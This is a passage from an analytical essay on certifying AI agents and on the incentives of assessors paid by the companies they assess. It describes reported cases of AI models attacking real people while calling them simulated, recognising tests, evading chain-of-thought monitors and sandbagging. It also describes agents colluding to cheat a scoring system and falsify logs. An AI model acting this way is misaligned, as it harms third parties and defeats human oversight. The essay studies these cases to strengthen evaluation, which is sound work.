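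During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the model's behaviour this mistake explained. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers stopped the recorded run just before the attack and added up to 16 facts to that summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program imitating the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and what the exercise allowed.

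After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. Still, the result counts heavily against any certificate that relies on an agent's answers about what it would do. Assessors have to watch what the agent does with its tools, as AIUC-1's testers do.

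The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from its greater awareness that the scenario might be a test of alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned agent can usually recognise tests. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent is misaligned. A well-aligned agent always passes the test. If a misaligned agent can't recognise tests and passes 10 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the assessor's estimate to about 2 per cent. If it can usually recognise them and passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the estimate only to about 19 per cent. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reached much the same conclusion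 about GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes its judgement that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" in either direction.

The 3/*n* bound also weakens when an agent recognises tests. If it recognises nine in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 500 of the 5,000 tests count, and the bound rises to 0.6 per cent. The assessor can't correct for this without knowing the share of tests the agent recognises, and an agent may recognise a test without showing any sign of it in its written reasoning.

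OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, as summarized in Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean developers are losing ground, since the tests become more misleading over time. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without a way to measure how often models recognize a test without saying so.

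Different tests can rank the same developer's models in opposite orders. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in the institute's own simulations later that month, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because the scenarios differed. A certifier who had used only one set of tests could therefore have reached either verdict, depending on which set it was.

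Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that misbehaves only when it believes nothing is real can still do harm, because it can mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Mythos 5, for example, described real people as simulated.

An AIUC-1 audit would probably not have predicted the July incident, because for cyberattacks it relies mainly on the model developer's own results. AISI had also accidentally given the model tasks with no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had not expected to need explicit instructions against manipulating people, because the models had received alignment training. Few testers would have thought to test such a situation beforehand.

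Tests can already check whether an agent discloses known obstacles when it reports on its work. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave them out. An assessor can test a refund agent for this by switching off the refund function and seeing whether the agent still tells customers that their money is on its way. A competent assessor could do this cheaply, and the result would help buyers more than many questions about the agent's values.

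### When the agent changes

OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show how quickly a certificate can go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and added two smaller models, Sol and Luna, to its system card on September 22. It published an update for both on October 7, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The card for GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26 in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the card for GPT-6.2 on November 17. All of this took less than 11 weeks, and AIUC-1 allows three months between technical tests.

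Newer versions aren't always safer. OpenAI saw GPT-6.2 become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects and adjusted how it handles high-risk requests. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI's comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a certificate that names only "GPT-6 Astra" doesn't identify which version the assessor tested.

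The shop using the agent can also change it. A manager who adds "be generous in December" to its instructions may change its behaviour more than a new model would, and the vendor may never hear about it. Adding a tool matters even more, because an agent newly able to edit addresses can make mistakes that no earlier test could have detected.

Small changes in an agent's behaviour are hard to detect, even if the agent is retested promptly. Suppose an update doubles the rate of wrong refunds from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. An assessor would need about 23,500 tests of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. A routine retest could easily miss it, though it would catch a much larger decline.

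### Agents that behave differently in groups

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The contractor also published a summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026).

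About 1,200 agents were taking a test of hacking skill in separate sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. They communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the results. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's count of more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

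A failure that is rare in one agent is more likely to occur somewhere in a large group. Suppose each agent has a 0.06 per cent chance of starting something forbidden, which is the upper limit after 5,000 tests without a failure. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one starts is about 51 per cent. This calculation assumes that agents fail independently, but if the others can read the first agent's messages and copy it, one failure can lead to hundreds more.

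An assessor who tests one agent at a time can't observe habits that spread from one agent to another. A retailer might run 50 copies of its refund agent, all able to read and write notes on customers' accounts. If one copy writes that claims under $60 need no evidence, the others may adopt the rule. To detect this, an assessor would have to run many copies together, with shared notes, long enough for a habit to spread.

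An audit of OpenAI's controls would have had a better chance of preventing the incident. An auditor could have found that the sandboxes were not fully isolated by trying to send a message from one to another, and could have checked whether an agent could alter the records of its own work. METR found that agents had falsified 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, according to noze, and Greenblatt adds that they tried to tamper with logs. Tamper-evident logs would help, but AIUC-1 leaves them optional.

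### Checking agents while they work

Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate need not rest on one round of tests. Assessors can retest after every change, test without notice and use recent customer messages with the names removed. Realistic inputs make tests harder for an agent to recognise and more like actual use. But small vendors can't pay for tens of thousands of new tests every time a developer updates a model.

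Monitoring agents in real use avoids most of the problems of making tests realistic. OpenAI monitors for signs of misalignment in all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Suppose an agent decides 2,000 claims a day for a shop, and an automatic monitor catches 90 per cent of its wrong decisions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of correct ones. Staff would have about 21 alerts a day to check, which would take under two hours at five minutes each. Reviewing every claim would take 167 hours.

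But many monitors depend on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. Because the model was instructed to hide in these tests, they don't show that it hides on its own. Mowshowitz accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts when they read both the reasoning and the actions.

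A model may also mislead a monitor without trying to. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that its targets were simulated. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding tools as evidence that a maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept reasoning like this. Ordinary network monitoring worked even though the model's explanations were wrong. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI itself discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

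Searching old records also helps, but a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The company found the fourth in a batch that the search had missed, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had a model review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This larger search found nothing else as serious. Few vendors of refund agents could afford a search on that scale, and many may not keep the records.

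Incident reports can improve everyone's tests, because each investigated incident gives certification assessors a new scenario to try. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 performed unusually badly on tests for biased reasoning and recklessness, the faults it had shown in earlier incidents. Tests designed around known failures can therefore identify a bad model, though in this case the evidence came after outside systems had been damaged.

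### Certifying controls instead of dispositions

Another reply is to certify the controls around an agent instead of its tendency to behave well. An assessor can attempt a $101 refund to check that the payment software enforces its $100 limit. If the software also allows only one refund per claim, 2,000 claims a day can't cost the shop more than $200,000, whatever the model generates. The $200,000 limit holds even if the agent recognises every test, which makes it the strongest claim on a typical certificate.

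The third layer of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for an outside auditor to assess whether a company's controls are working, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model itself has good intentions.

Controls can't block harm that comes through actions the agent must be allowed to take. A customer-service agent must be able to write to customers, so no permission setting will stop it from writing something false. Controls can also be set up incorrectly. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave them access. An assessor should therefore attack the controls as thoroughly as the agent, and repeat the attack whenever the settings change.

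### Four levels of assurance

Deeper access would let assessors check more of what companies tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Some of its many contributors work at AIUC, METR and Apollo Research, which assess or certify AI, so these contributors have an interest in more auditing.

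| Level | Time and access | What auditors can support | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing through the model's software interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability in this system | Abilities that only expert testers could bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals; unredacted safety documents, logs and interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
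| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and staff; continuous monitoring | The company has hidden no major training run | Corrupted monitoring; collusion; unknown weaknesses in alignment methods |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company complies, even if it is determined to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

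Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

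The levels mostly measure protection against a company that misleads its auditors, not against a model that behaves well only in tests. The two kinds of protection overlap, since AAL-2 auditors would look for deliberate underperformance and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. But even at AAL-3, auditors who trust the company completely could miss a flaw in the methods that everyone uses to align models.

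The proposal would fill one important gap in product certificates, because it also covers a company's internal use of its models. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during tests rather than in products on sale, so a certificate for a finished agent wouldn't have covered any of them. An AAL-2 audit of OpenAI could have examined how it isolated agents during testing, but the auditors could have found the weakness only if they had sampled that part of the company.

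The refund agent's vendor can't obtain the higher levels on its own because it rents its base model and has no internals or training records to show an assessor. Its certificate would have to rely on a separate audit of the model's developer, and lose part of its basis if that audit expired. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

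### What interpretability adds today

Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, could eventually reduce the problem of models recognizing tests. If assessors could see when a model internally represented its situation as a test, they could discard those results and calculate the bound from the rest. They might also find a hidden aim that never appears in the model's words.

No assessor can yet certify that a model is aligned by examining its internals. Current methods can give assessors leads to follow up, but they can't reliably show what a model's goals are. Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors at AAL-2 use access to internals to investigate suspicious behaviour, and they leave comprehensive interpretability research to AAL-3.

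For now, the full chain of thought is often more useful. AISI's researchers learned from it that Mythos 5 was justifying its attacks with invalid arguments, which its actions alone would not have revealed. But the chain of thought is becoming less dependable, and OpenAI concludes from its results on GPT-6 Astra that auditors need methods besides reading it.

### What an assessor can honestly certify

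An assessor with good access to the refund agent could now justify claims such as these:

- This version of the agent, with these instructions and tools, made no wrong refund in 5,000 fresh claims drawn from the shop's records. Its error rate on similar claims is therefore unlikely to exceed 0.06 per cent.
- The payment software blocked every attempt to refund more than $100.
- Skilled attackers failed to obtain another customer's address in 2,000 attempts.
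- The logs recorded every tool call during the assessment, and nobody on the test team could alter them unnoticed.
- The vendor has a working procedure for switching the agent off, and it took 40 seconds.

The evidence can't justify broader claims:

- The agent is aligned, or will behave the same way when it detects no test.
- No attacker can take control of it.
- It will remain as reliable after the next change to its model, tools or instructions.
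- A thousand copies will behave as safely as one.
- The chance that it contributes to a catastrophe is below one in a million.

Assessors can get somewhat closer to testing alignment by comparing an agent's behaviour under different conditions. To test whether a refund agent approves more doubtful claims when no supervisor will review them, they could send it matching claims, half with signs that someone will check and half without. If the agent normally approves about half of such claims, roughly 4,400 of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points in approval rates. A large difference would be a good reason to refuse a certificate. Without a large difference, the assessor could certify that apparent supervision made little difference in these tests, but the agent might have recognised both halves as tests.

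## Whether assessors paid by the companies they assess are reliable

Even a well-designed test is of little use to a buyer if the assessor has a reason to report the results generously. Under AIUC-1, the refund agent's vendor chooses its auditor, decides which agent to put forward, pays the fee and can hire a different firm next year. A legal duty to be audited doesn't remove this problem by itself, since large developers in Illinois will also choose and pay their auditors.

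### How the client can influence the result

Letting companies pay their own assessors can distort results even if the assessors are honest. Suppose each assessor mistakenly passes one bad agent in five. If the vendor of a bad agent hires one assessor and accepts the verdict, it has a 20 per cent chance of getting a certificate. If it can try three assessors and hide the failures from buyers, its chance rises to 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³), provided the assessors' mistakes are independent. A certification scheme could prevent this by making assessors register each assessment before it starts.

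A company can also get a flattering report from a strict assessor by narrowing the scope of the assessment. For example, it could submit a version of its agent that answers questions about refunds but can't issue them.

Repeat business gives assessors another reason to be lenient. If an assessor makes $15,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for six years, a failing report puts $90,000 at risk. A lenient report harms the assessor only if somebody discovers the mistake, and a rare fault may go unnoticed for years.

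### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the client loses its influence over the auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the scheme they studied, a private auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state regulator.

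The system already had safeguards that seemed strong. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for filing inaccurate reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the measurements they reported.

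The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, for 20 per cent of readings |
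| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Audits that falsely reported pollution within the limit | 29 per cent | About 6 per cent |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

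Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

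In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

Because the researchers introduced the new rules as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could offset a higher fee with a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. Repeat checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. A randomly assigned auditor would still skip some of the work if the fee didn't cover it.

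The researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other industries. Pollution is also easier to recheck than alignment, but a second laboratory could recheck a refund agent if the vendor kept the tested version available. Suppose the first assessor reports no wrong refunds in 5,000 claims and the second finds ten in another 5,000 of the same kind. If both had tested equally well, the chance of all ten errors falling in the second set would be (½)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The owner of the standard would have good reason to investigate the first assessor.

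Even auditors with better incentives can be misled if a company behaves better during an audit than at other times. Plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on those days. Similarly, an AI agent that recognises a test may behave better during it.

### Who pays for factory audits

Many clothing and electronics brands use outside auditors to check suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe conditions. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the audit team was less experienced, less trained or all male.

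This study was not an experiment, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have run somewhat better factories. But its result on payment agrees with the one from Gujarat. For AI agents, this suggests that a shop should trust a report more if the shop or its insurer commissioned the report.

The finding on repeat visits is harder to act on, because an assessor who already knows an agent should notice changes faster. A scheme can change the people on the team and still keep much of that knowledge by passing on the previous members' notes.

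### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank that assembled a mortgage-backed security usually chose and paid the agencies that rated it. No general law required a rating, but US rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many funds could buy only those securities.

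The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006, partly because the rating agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that incentives also mattered. One found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The other compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

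Credit rating agencies had long argued that their reputations kept them honest. Reputation should have been a stronger check on them than on AI assessors, because the public can see whether a bond defaults. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

### The PIP breast implants

EU law required breast implants to have a certificate from a notified body before sale. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, approved the quality system and design documents of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after about 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A British review later found the implants were about two to six times as likely to rupture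 as other brands.

TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP over ten years, all announced in advance. It did not examine PIP's purchase records or test finished implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to check records, test devices or visit unannounced unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

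PIP's case differed from that of the rating agencies because PIP deceived its certifier. Even an assessor with no financial interest could have missed the fraud if it had only read the documents and announced its visits in advance. An AI agent vendor could cheat similarly by submitting an agent built on an expensive model and selling one built on a cheaper model. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires unannounced audits, with tests of samples, at least once every five years. An assessor of agents could buy the product anonymously and compare it with the version it had certified.

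### AIUC as author, tester, certifier and insurer

AIUC-1 has most of the same conflicts, because the company that writes the standard, tests agents and issues certificates also sells insurance for certified agents. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the critic Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Easier requirements would attract more vendors, and a higher pass rate would mean more certificates and more insurance customers. The same article calls the rating agencies' business model the closest precedent.

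AIUC's founders reply that their company loses money when certified agents fail, because it insures them. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose a faulty agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, an expected loss of $100,000, and AIUC would earn $30,000 for certifying it. If AIUC insured the whole loss at a premium suited to a sound agent, it would expect to lose money by passing the faulty one. If the policy paid at most $1 million, the expected claim would be $20,000, and AIUC would profit from passing the agent. If only one in four certified vendors bought this capped policy, the expected claim would average $5,000. AIUC would lose even less if another insurer carried part of the risk, as is common.

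Insurance is still a better safeguard than reputation alone, and the rating agencies had nothing like it. To judge how strong the safeguard is, a buyer can ask the vendor whether AIUC insures the agent, for how much, and who would bear the loss.

The division of work also offers some protection. The vendor can look for an undemanding auditor to review its settings and documents, but it can't choose a lenient tester, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. AIUC could still lower its requirements for everyone, and no outside body accredits it.

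### What the White House Accord leaves undefined

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the main US commitment to outside assessment of the most capable models. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the major risks.

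Avani Desai runs Schellman, an AIUC-1 auditor, and the article discloses that the firm sells the kind of assurance the article discusses. Her criticism that the Accord lacks definitions is correct, and anyone can confirm it by reading the Accord. The firm's interest matters more when judging her remedies, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, because established audit firms could meet such requirements more easily than small research groups.

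These remedies would also let the developer choose and pay its assessor. Gujarat already required auditors to be qualified and periodically approved when 29 per cent of its audits were false. California's AB 1405 also lets clients choose their auditors, though it restricts auditors' past work for a client and their job-seeking.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI have each gone further than the Accord's wording by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

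METR is funded mainly by donations. It has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing from those companies. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may disclose that it has removed information and whether its conclusions depended on that information.

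In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. An assessor worried about losing its contract might have left out the second finding.

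The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a legitimate reason, since publishing such details could intensify the race between developers. But the cuts also mean that outsiders can't check METR's judgement and have to trust it.

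Redactions on that scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI chose four organisations for a pilot it announced on November 16. Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internals.

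The assessors' own announcements give the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
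| Scope | Broad access for risk assessment | Four questions about subversion | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within set categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for any non-public information |

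*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could exclude the most revealing evidence, such as an engineer's account of a manager who overruled a warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may still say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

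The ban on publishing about internal-only models matters because most of the serious incidents in 2026 happened before or outside commercial release. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them even though the public can't read them. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who take part. Screening them for security risks is reasonable, but no company should be able to reject an examiner for being too critical, and outsiders may struggle to tell which reason was behind a rejection.

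OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors made them public. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but much less for evidence that a model shouldn't be released, because that evidence is of little use after the release. METR published its October assessment of Anthropic within about five weeks, so redaction did not delay it for long.

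Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire is less clearly independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may still improve OpenAI's models, but a buyer or regulator shouldn't treat it as an audit.

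The pilot also falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers made the same complaint. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger than any of OpenAI's four in scope and time. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, so both companies use several assessors.

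### Access can replace the fee

An assessor that refuses payment can still fear losing access to a company's models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. If an evaluator's work depends on access to the most advanced models, losing that access could hurt it as much as losing a client hurts an audit firm.

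Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar connections might have to withdraw from an audit. But few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know one another. Strict rules on friendships could exclude most of the competent assessors, so disclosure and a second opinion from another assessor are more practical for now.

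METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism. But it concerned a threshold rather than a release worth billions of dollars. Nobody yet knows what either side would do if an evaluator concluded that a finished model was too dangerous to sell.

### Which safeguards AI schemes already have

The Gujarat package has the strongest evidence, because it was tested in a randomised experiment that also measured pollution. The factory and PIP cases suggest other useful features, but the evidence for them is less certain. The evidence for the right to publish is the weakest so far, because it comes mainly from METR's recent work.

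| Feature | Where the evidence comes from | Current AI schemes that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else assigns the assessor | Gujarat | None of the main certification, audit or embedded schemes |
| The assessed company doesn't pay the assessor | Gujarat, factory audits | METR's assessments; Transluce's pilot |
| Another assessor repeats a sample of the work | Gujarat | None as a routine; the FRONTIER Act would let the government order it |
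| Pay depends on accuracy | Gujarat | None |
| Surprise visits and tests of what customers receive | PIP | EU rules for medical devices, including those with AI |
| The assessor can publish and disclose redactions | METR's reviews | METR at Anthropic; Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |

Government-funded testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, come closest to assigned assessors. The institute's simulations produced less favourable results for GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI's own tests did. But it too relies on companies for early access to their models.

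Repeat checks would be the easiest feature to add to AIUC-1. If an independent laboratory charged $15,000 to repeat the technical tests on one agent, checking a random fifth of certified agents would add an average of $3,000 to the cost of each certificate. AIUC could publish how often the laboratory's results differed from the original ones, which would be a better response to its critics than its insurance is.

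For frontier developers, independent funding is further along than independent selection. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. Public money would help, but the experience in Gujarat suggests it should come with repeat checks and assessors whom the developer can't choose or dismiss. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has pointed out that repeating a frontier assessment may require access to the model's weights. A law would probably have to guarantee that access.

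## How voluntary schemes and legal duties have changed company behaviour

Researchers have studied voluntary certificates and compulsory inspections in other industries for years, because they can measure pollution, injuries or junk mail. The evidence for AI is more limited and comes mainly from one city's audit law for hiring software and several years of promises by developers.

### Joining a scheme and improving because of it

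Suppose that a year after a certification scheme starts, certified refund agents make 5 wrong payments in 10,000 and uncertified agents make 10. The scheme may have made its members' agents better (improvement), or the vendors that applied may already have had better agents (selection). The table shows three possible histories, in wrong payments per 10,000.

| | Vendors that certify | Other vendors |
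|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 5 before, 5 after | 10 before, 10 after |
| Improvement only | 10 before, 5 after | 10 before, 10 after |
| Poor vendors join and improve | 18 before, 12 after | 10 before, 10 after |

A shop that compares certified with uncertified agents at the end of the year can't tell whether certification improved the agents or better vendors chose to certify, because both lead to identical figures. If poor vendors join and the scheme cuts their errors by a third, certified agents still look worse than the rest.

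A shop choosing an agent doesn't need to know whether certification improves vendors or only identifies the good ones, but a legislature does. If certification only identifies good vendors, making it compulsory won't reduce errors. If it improves the vendors that go through it, a legal duty might extend that benefit to those that would never volunteer.

Random assignment, as in the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, separates a scheme's effect from existing differences between companies. But companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so researchers have to compare members with non-members and adjust for the differences they can measure.

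### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from private certifiers to show that they handled personal data properly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed the seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs sites offered and looked for spyware.

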